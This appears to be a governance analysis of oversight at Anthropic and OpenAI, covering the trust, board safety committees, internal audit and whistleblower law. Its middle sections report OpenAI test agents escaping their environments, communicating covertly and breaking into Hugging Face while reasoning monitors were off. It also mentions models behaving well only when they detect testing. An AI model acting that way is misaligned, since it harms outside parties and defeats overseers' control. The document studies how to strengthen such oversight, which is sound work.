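Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. It added that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

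The charter gave the trust more protection than this suggests. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post about an earlier version of the charter, found that the Class T share would exist until the trust decided to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's power until then. The post called this reading "crazy" and probably a misunderstanding. But loops found something similar in the 2026 version, where converting the share required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock.

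Protecting the Class T share does not necessarily protect the trustees. The trust is governed by a separate contract, the trust agreement, and loops reasoned that any means of dissolving the trust had to be in that contract. If stockholders can rewrite it, they could install different trustees without touching the share. loops also thought the voting agreement, another document, might oblige the trust to elect particular people. Neither agreement was public in early October.

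The registration statement settled part of the dispute by showing that holders of Class A shares can't outvote the trust on the board seats it fills, and that Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The critics were therefore right that the trust's power is limited, although they expected the threat to come from investors.

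The limit matters most in a dispute over safety, the case the trust exists for. If the trustees' directors dismissed Amodei over such a dispute, he and his sister would have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC and would need only two more founders to direct its share of the vote. Whether they won would then depend on Anthropic's employees, who have shares to protect, as the staff who revolted at OpenAI did, and can now see what those shares are worth.

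A threat of dismissal is less credible if the decision might be overruled. In the earlier example, removing a chief executive was worth 20 units to the mission. If the trustees expected a 75% chance that founders and employees would reverse the decision, the expected gain would be only 5 units. Much of the disruption would happen anyway, so directors might not attempt the removal.

A formal employee vote could also help. OpenAI's employees had no say over the board, so they could resist only by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Employees who can vote have less need to make that threat, and a vote gives the directors time to publish their evidence. Some employees might support the board if its case were strong, and if it lost because its case was weak, the company would probably survive.

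Some scholars think a trust that nobody could remove would be worse. Fortune (2026) describes work by Fried and others on what they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and others warn that such directors could harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. The scholars prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's trust.

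Trustees can make mistakes, and a self-selecting group of four or five people has few ways to notice them. But the value of an override depends on who holds it. Investors as a group might end a trust because it was failing, or because it was costing them money by doing its job. Founders and employees know the company far better, but they are also the people whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to check. An override that also required the consent of somebody with no stake in Anthropic would deal with bad trustees with less risk to good ones.

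### The president on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee the nomination of directors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

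The exemption exists because a controlling owner can protect its own interests without a committee of independent directors. At Anthropic, the trust qualifies the company for this exemption, which benefits an executive whom the trust is meant to help oversee.

Her seat gives her little extra formal power. The trust can elect whomever it likes to its four seats, and the founders already decide the other three elections. But a nominating committee often also recommends committee assignments and reviews directors' performance, so it could influence who serves on the safety and risk committee. It may also be the first to suggest candidates to the trustees, who work part-time and may welcome a ready-made list when they need a director quickly.

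OpenAI's agreement with California rules out an appointment like hers, and Anthropic could adopt the same rule voluntarily. Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, would be an obvious choice to chair such a committee.

### How far the design protects the mission

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance by letting experts in AI and ethics elect directors. The approach has a practical advantage because it changes only who chooses the directors, and courts and investors already understand what a director is and what she owes the company.

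Anthropic also thought the design would spare it OpenAI's troubles. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer had some basis in law, because OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's must weigh investors' interests along with the mission. But that duty doesn't stop a board from dismissing a popular chief executive without preparing for the reaction, or stop his staff from leaving.

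*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, treats the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. That description is fair, and the experiment has produced few results so far. The trust has shown that it can recruit well-known directors, but nobody outside Anthropic has seen it remove a director or back one in a dispute with the founders.

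The design also protects Anthropic from shareholders' votes, but not from the pressure of its financial commitments. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could easily afford to hold back one model for eight weeks. A slowdown of several years would be much harder to reconcile with those contracts, even if the trust had filled every board seat it is entitled to fill.

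## Board committees that can delay a model release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can order OpenAI to hold back a model, a power Anthropic's trustees do not have over their company. By May 2026, the SSC had formally asked for a delay twice. Its main weakness is that it may not learn of a danger until a model is ready for release, and some of the worst dangers arise earlier.

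### From advice to a power to halt

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was also OpenAI's chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on his own launches.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became independent in September 2024. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) names Zico Kolter as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee has five members, three of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

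The restructuring agreements gave the committee more power. According to Delaware News (2025), it can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI writes those thresholds, so without this power an executive could answer any objection by saying that the model had met them. In the hypothetical launch, a 3% success rate at writing malware might fall within the company's limits, but the SSC could still insist on the eight-week fix.

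### How a launch reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Staff first test the model for dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. For major releases, executives also brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests.

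The table shows how the hypothetical malware finding would move along this route. The third column is partly inference, because OpenAI has not published what happens when a step stalls.

| Step | Information available | If nobody acts | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model | All 400 attempts, with transcripts | No report, so the review cannot start | The Safety Advisory Group, by asking for more evidence |
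| The Safety Advisory Group recommends | The staff's report | Executives wait, or decide without advice | The chief executive or his delegate |
| Executives decide | The report and the recommendation | No launch | The SSC or the Foundation's board |
| The SSC approves, delays or halts | The executives' briefing, and whatever else the committee requests | Unclear | The Foundation's full board, probably |

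The framework sets no deadline for any of these steps, so the planned launch date becomes the deadline for all of them. The engineer in the example found the problem three weeks before launch. If the Safety Advisory Group takes one week and the executives take another, the committee has one week left. A director who works six hours a week for the company would have about six hours to decide on a delay that could reduce its value by $4 billion.

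If the SSC hasn't decided by the end of that week, the outcome depends on which of its powers applies. If OpenAI Group needs the committee's approval, the launch must wait. If the committee only has the power to halt a launch, the launch goes ahead unless the members agree in time to stop it. The restructuring agreements mention both powers, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would show how they relate. A rule requiring the committee's written approval for every major model release would make delay the default and give executives a reason to send the papers early.

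The Foundation's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent, which is also unpublished. A board can usually revoke authority it delegates to a committee. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to keep this committee, but they may not stop the other directors from replacing a member who delays too many launches.

### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified about the committee's work on May 12, 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

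The public does not know which models he meant, how long their releases were delayed or what worried the committee. The two requests may have come before or after the restructuring. His words could describe a two-day delay so that members could finish reading, or a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard.

Even so, the testimony is the best available evidence that a board committee at an AI developer has affected the timing of a launch. Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI was a defendant, so he had reason to present it well, but OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false answer. His mention of a "final review" suggests that launches wait for the committee, but a committee that "requests" a delay sounds less powerful than one that withholds its approval.

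Executives have not pushed back, perhaps because they accept that the committee has final authority, or perhaps because it has asked for delays only when they were willing to wait. A dispute in which the executives objected and lost would distinguish between these explanations, but none has become public.

Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A director can ask for the transcripts behind a 97% refusal rate without accusing anyone, and the launch slips while staff find them. Such delays could also become routine, which on Adams and Ferreira's account would make a chief executive more willing to share information. However, the committee can only cause this kind of delay if it knows which transcripts to request.

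### What the committee is known to have done about Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team noticed in late May that models being tested had reached the internet. The later dates in the table come mainly from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Not For Private Gain, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

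| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents going online and using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, and the company repairs it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | The break-in reaches its peak, and OpenAI does not know that its agents are responsible |
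| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another internal tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The attack peaked more than six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

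The published accounts show that the warnings in May and June reached an internal team and the on-call staff, but do not show them going higher in the company. By July 20, OpenAI's investigators knew what had happened, but it is not public when Altman and the directors first heard of the earlier escapes. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about those escapes.

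The committee is first known to have been involved after the break-in. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on stricter controls in its research systems and their impact. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026) that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and under SSC oversight. On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

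On this evidence, we can learn little from the incident about the committee's judgement, since it may have had nothing to judge until the damage was done, but we can learn more about the company's reporting. A staff member on call at the end of June had to decide whether a test should continue, and apparently no rule required that decision to go to anyone who answered to the Foundation. A committee that had heard in May that agents were getting out of their test environments could at least have asked what would happen the next time.

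One remedy would be to require staff to tell the SSC's chair within a day whenever a model gets out of a test environment. The chair could receive many such reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

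If the number is right, a committee member who spent an hour on each case would need 80 hours, more than a quarter of the time a busy director spends on board work in a year. Somebody would have to sort the serious cases from the trivial ones, and if executives did this, the committee would again depend on them.

### Why a check before release can come too late

The model that carried out most of the break-in was a research prototype. According to OpenAI, it was for internal use only and was never intended for release. Even a strict SSC would therefore never have reviewed it before a launch. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale, but it also did its damage during a test.

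A model may also have the fewest restraints during testing. OpenAI switched off its product safeguards to measure how capable the models were without them. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's acknowledgement that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A safety report written for a launch describes the model with its safeguards in place, so even a director who reads it closely may learn nothing about the risks of the tests that produced it.

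Training can create a fault that is hard to remove by the time of release. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. If so, a committee that reviews the model only at the end has no part in the months of decisions that shaped it, and an eight-week delay may not be enough to undo their effects.

Christiano, the SSC's newest member, worries most that people could lose control once AI systems automate AI research. This danger also has little to do with releases, because a developer could run such systems for months on its own computers without selling access to anyone. If the SSC acted only on releases, it could miss this danger.

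The SSC's formal remit covers the safety and security of "model development and deployment", and its power to require safeguards could reasonably include stopping a test or a training run. But halting a release is the only such measure the agreements name. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the SSC may also stop training, testing and internal use.

OpenAI's policies differ in how fully they cover models used internally. The Preparedness Framework applies to these models, but OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and it does not mention the SSC's newer powers. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework mostly covers models released to the public.

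A developer can practically stop work on a model before its release, as OpenAI did after the incident. In August it paused some training and testing of its Astra model until the work met stricter security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. The SSC could make such decisions in advance if it reviewed each large training run before it began, each new model before staff started using it, and each plan to test a model with its safeguards off. That would add perhaps three reviews per model to the one at launch, and the members are already short of time.

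### Five part-time members

If each of the five members spent 300 hours a year only on the SSC, together they would work 1,500 hours, about three-quarters of one full-time job. They have less time than that because they must also deal with the Foundation's grants, and most of them with OpenAI Group's finances.

A committee can make up for this with staff, but the Foundation has no known oversight staff. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. For most of the period he described, then, any help the committee had must have come from the company's staff or from outside. OpenAI has not published a budget for the committee. The agreement under which OpenAI Group supplies the Foundation with people and resources is confidential, so the SSC may have more support than outsiders can see.

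OpenAI gave a partial answer in 2024 when it described the committee. It promised the members regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after a release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact is valuable because an engineer who can speak to Kolter directly doesn't need several managers to pass on her finding. Christiano has also written that he is encouraged by how seriously the other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders take the risks.

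But the people on those teams work for the executives, who set their pay and can reorganise them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the SSC depends on such a team and has no known say over its size or its leader.

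A small office that answered only to the committee would reduce this dependence. Its staff could read the test logs, sort the incident reports and tell the members which questions to ask. Five specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in a year. The Foundation could easily afford this, but people with the right skills are scarce and OpenAI Group wants to hire them too.

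### What worked at banks

Research on banks gives some idea of how much authority such staff would need. In their study of risk management, Ellul and Yerramilli covered more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index from six items. Four of them concerned the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and limiting the bank's risks:

- whether the bank had one
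- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's.

The other two items were how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent members had experience in banking or finance.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results, better stock returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Over the whole 16 years, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

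A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason it avoids them. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods meant to deal with this problem, but they could not assign risk officers to banks at random. A bank's losses also show up in its accounts and share price, whereas an AI developer can take a serious risk for years with no visible loss.

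Most items in the index measure the standing of one full-time executive who can say no to colleagues every day, so a committee with expert members would earn a bank only part of its score. The SSC does well on expertise, but how often it meets is not public. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. A strong committee would want a say in choosing his successor and in deciding whether that person's pay depends on launch dates.

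### Notice without a veto at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust appointed to the board. KSL reports that Anthropic described the committee in its filing for the share sale. Because it is part of the company's own board, the committee is closer to daily decisions than OpenAI's SSC. But its members must balance the mission against investors' returns, whereas the SSC's members owe their duty only to the mission. No agreement with a regulator protects the committee, so Anthropic's board could narrow its role or dissolve it. The committee also has only two members, so if Narasimhan wanted to delay a launch and Liddell did not, the question would have to go to the full board.

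Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, links the safeguards a model needs to what the model can do. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, to the latter post in 2024. If the two decided to proceed, they first had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the report on the model's capabilities and any internal or external feedback.

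That rule gave directors and trustees the report before launch, which is more than OpenAI's directors had when ChatGPT came out. But it did not give them a veto. Directors who disliked the decision would have needed a majority of the board to stop it, and the trustees could only have lobbied the directors or replaced them. The policy also set no minimum period between notice and launch, so a day's notice would have met the rule without leaving directors or trustees time to act.

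The board had more power over the policy than over any single model, because it had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. If Anthropic followed its procedure, the board consulted the trustees and approved this change about seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the directors.

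The new approach is defensible, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it makes a director's job harder. She could check a fixed rule against a test report, whereas to judge whether Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause, she has to rely heavily on what executives tell her about their competitors.

### The committee in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its new outside assessments as support for its commitments under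 the accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a board safety committee before signing the accord, so it may change little for them. It could matter more at the other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not mission-controlled. Directors there generally have to justify an expensive delay as good for stockholders in the long run. A committee would not change that duty, but it would at least make certain directors responsible for asking about safety.

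The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could satisfy it with a committee that meets twice a year to hear a presentation. To match the SSC's formal powers, the committees would need the right to halt a release. They would also need staff, prompt incident reports, and authority over training and testing to avoid the SSC's problems.

### The legal duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to monitor their company's gravest risks. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, stockholders have been able to sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. They must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, and for more than 20 years after the decision, stockholders seldom succeeded.

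*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several worrying inspection results, but the board minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them.

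The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who had earlier been the judge in the Oracle case, wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The directors argued that the company had to follow food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Strine found this insufficient because the directors themselves had to try to set up a system that would bring food safety to their attention. The parties later settled for $60 million.

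*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors. After the first crash, the board allegedly treated the matter as a public relations problem and left the planes in service. The Court of Chancery let the claim go ahead on both grounds, that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it ignored the warning of the first crash. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

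For a developer of powerful AI models, model safety is at least as central to the business as food safety was at Blue Bell. A board that has set up a committee like the SSC has done what Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors allegedly failed to do, so a claim that it had no oversight system would probably fail. Directors who never heard about the escapes in May and June cannot have knowingly ignored them. But they have heard about them now, and if another model escapes, a stockholder could cite the July break-in as the warning.

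Courts have applied the duty mainly to breaches of law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. Dangerous conduct by an AI model can be either a breach of law or a business risk. California's AI safety law makes some of it a legal matter, because a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's framework under that law mostly concerns released models, so the law gives directors a clearer reason to monitor launches than tests. California's suit over the Hugging Face incident could change this, because it alleges that OpenAI's testing practices were unlawful. If the court agrees, directors will find it much harder to treat an escape during a test as a purely technical matter for the staff on call.

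## Sources of information that executives do not control

Some OpenAI employees knew that agents were escaping from test environments weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Not For Private Gain* quotes one who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Besides executives, directors can hear from their own staff and advisers, internal auditors, employees who report a concern, and outside evaluators. But executives often control these people's pay, access or jobs.

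| Source | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss it | What it can see | How its findings reach directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board staff and advisers | The board, unless the company lends them | Whatever the directors are entitled to see | Directly |
| Internal audit | Ideally the board, though executives often influence pay and budgets | In principle, everything in the company | Directly, usually through the audit committee |
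| Employee reports | Executives employ the person who reports | What she comes across in her job | Through a channel the company runs, or by a letter to the board |
| Outside evaluators | Whoever signs the contract, so far apparently executives | What the contract allows | Depends on the contract, unless the evaluator publishes |

An extra source is useful even if it often misses things. In the earlier example, a finding that had to pass through five people reached the directors about one time in three. If an auditor independently found and reported the same problem half the time, the directors would hear of it about two times in three. An executive who expects the directors to find out anyway also has less reason to stay silent. The gain is smaller if the same obstacle blocks both routes, for instance if engineers are as afraid to talk to the auditor as to their managers.

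### Staff and advisers who work for the board

In the hypothetical launch, an analyst working for the board's safety committee could ask for the transcripts of all 400 attempts to get malware from the model and tell the committee what the 97% refusal rate leaves out. No manager would edit her note. But if the company had lent her to the committee, she would eventually return to a job under the executives whose test she had criticised.

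OpenAI Group could lend the Foundation such staff under the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish figures on the SSC's funding, staff and access to technology so that outsiders can track them from year to year.

A board can also hire a law firm or technical consultants to answer a single question. In US listed companies, the audit committee has a legal right to engage its own advisers at the company's expense. Federal law does not give safety committees this right, so a developer would have to write it into the committee's charter.

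Advisers can still miss what employees know. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially. Altman was already back in charge, so an employee with evidence against him would have had to trust that her name would not reach him. If she chose not to tell the lawyers what she knew, reviewing documents could not have made up for it.

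### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for a company and check whether it manages its risks properly. They take no part in the work they examine and report to the board rather than to senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic adopt this practice, which is standard in banking.

In his account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate. In the hypothetical launch, the risk officer might report the 97% refusal rate, and the auditor would explain why that figure is misleading.

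Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's safety tests may mislead its board. The company may never have tested for a particular danger, and a laboratory result may not predict what happens with real users. The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause is expensive, so the people who apply the framework have a strong reason to conclude the safeguards are adequate.

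Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors, although he acknowledges that this is not a typical part of an auditor's job. An engineer could then report a dangerous result to someone outside her chain of command without sending confidential material outside the company.

He concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so he recommends hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance specialists and teaching them to audit.

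Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out the design in more detail. They distinguish three subjects for an audit:

- the model, including its dangerous abilities and whether it refuses harmful requests
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response
- governance, including who can stop a release and when staff must report a problem to the board.

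Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance changes more slowly, so an audit of it costs less and stays useful for longer. Before the Hugging Face incident, an audit of systems and governance would probably have been the most useful. The auditors could have asked whether OpenAI's monitors were running during its cyber tests, and whom the staff on call had to tell when an agent escaped.

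Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days. A company that audited its models once a year could therefore release three major models between audits. The researchers consider quarterly, continuous and on-demand reviews as alternatives, and suggest different schedules for different subjects.

Auditors' findings also depend on what information they can access. They would learn from policies and organisation charts that OpenAI had a procedure for incidents, but they would need incident records and interviews to learn whether staff followed it, and logs to check a test result. Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit inside the company who can call on outside specialists. The head can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists see only what their task requires.

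According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They may use internal auditors or outsiders for the assessment.

### Who has adopted it

When Schuett wrote his article, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function. OpenAI has since begun to build one, and in mid-2026 it advertised two senior posts on a new audit team. The more technical post, described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, would involve examining system logs, code repositories, security monitoring, the governance of models and human oversight. If OpenAI gives its auditors this access, they could discover a problem like the May escapes for themselves.

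The advertisement leaves the auditors' independence less certain. OpenAI lists the team under its finance department, says the team's reports will go to executives and regulators as well as the board, and doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the team's head. Under the profession's standards, the board should authorise both decisions. The post pays $342,000 to $380,000 plus equity, so an auditor whose findings delayed a launch might reduce the value of her own shares. OpenAI wants auditors who will "manage risk without creating unnecessary barriers", which is reasonable for an expense system but could discourage an auditor from recommending that the company stop a test.

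The other post, described in OpenAI's *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, mainly covers accounting, payroll, tax and legal compliance. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so preparing for a share listing could explain the new team at least as well as the events of the summer.

Anthropic also has an internal audit team. Anthropic's *Senior Manager, IT SOX* advertises a job on that team covering the computer systems behind the company's financial reports. "SOX" refers to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US accounting rules. According to Anthropic, the person hired helps report on compliance to the board and its audit committee. The team may have wider duties, but this post would not involve telling directors whether a safety test was any good. Neither company has publicly shown that its auditors have reviewed a decision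 to release a model.

### Audits and theft at charities

Some evidence on audits comes from charities. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), Harris, Petrovits and Yetman studied when US charities lose assets to theft or misuse. Charities must state on their annual tax return whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets during the year. A diversion is significant if it exceeds the lowest of $250,000, 5% of the year's receipts and 5% of total assets.

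The study used about 1,500 annual observations from 2008 to 2012. Charities with better governance were less likely to report a diversion. The factors most strongly linked to a lower risk were audits, monitoring by lenders and government grantors, and keeping management in-house.

A well-run charity may both pay for audits and hire honest staff, so the audits may not be what prevents theft. The study also counts only the thefts that charities discovered and admitted. Audits should uncover some thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, which would make audited charities report more. Audited charities reported fewer thefts, so audits may prevent more theft than the figures suggest.

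This supports outside checks on managers in general but gives little guidance on checking AI models. An accountant can compare a charity's books with its bank statements, but a safety auditor has no equivalent record of everything a model can do. Lenders and grantors can also withhold money if they dislike what they find. An AI auditor would have much less influence if its findings had no consequences for the company.

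### Anonymous reports under California law

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

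The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. If an OpenAI engineer accused Altman, for example, the company would have to share her report with the other directors, but the law would not entitle him to read it.

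The law refers to the reports themselves rather than a summary, which makes editing harder. But the company still runs the channel, and executives who are not accused also see the reports. In a small team, the details may reveal who wrote a report. If only one engineer ran the 400 malware attempts, everyone would know who had reported them.

Quarterly delivery is also slow. If OpenAI sent its directors reports at the end of each calendar quarter, they would not have received one filed on July 1 until the end of September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The law sets only a minimum frequency, so a developer could send urgent reports the day they are filed.

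At OpenAI, "directors" probably means the directors of OpenAI Group. Kolter should still receive the reports through his guaranteed access as an observer, but Christiano might not.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report these dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. An employee who sues must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The law's list of recipients for these reports does not include outside safety evaluators.

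### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. On October 8 they published a letter addressed to OpenAI's directors and the SSC, among others.

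Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that had reviewed the incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

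Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quotes his claim that the company fired all three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation".

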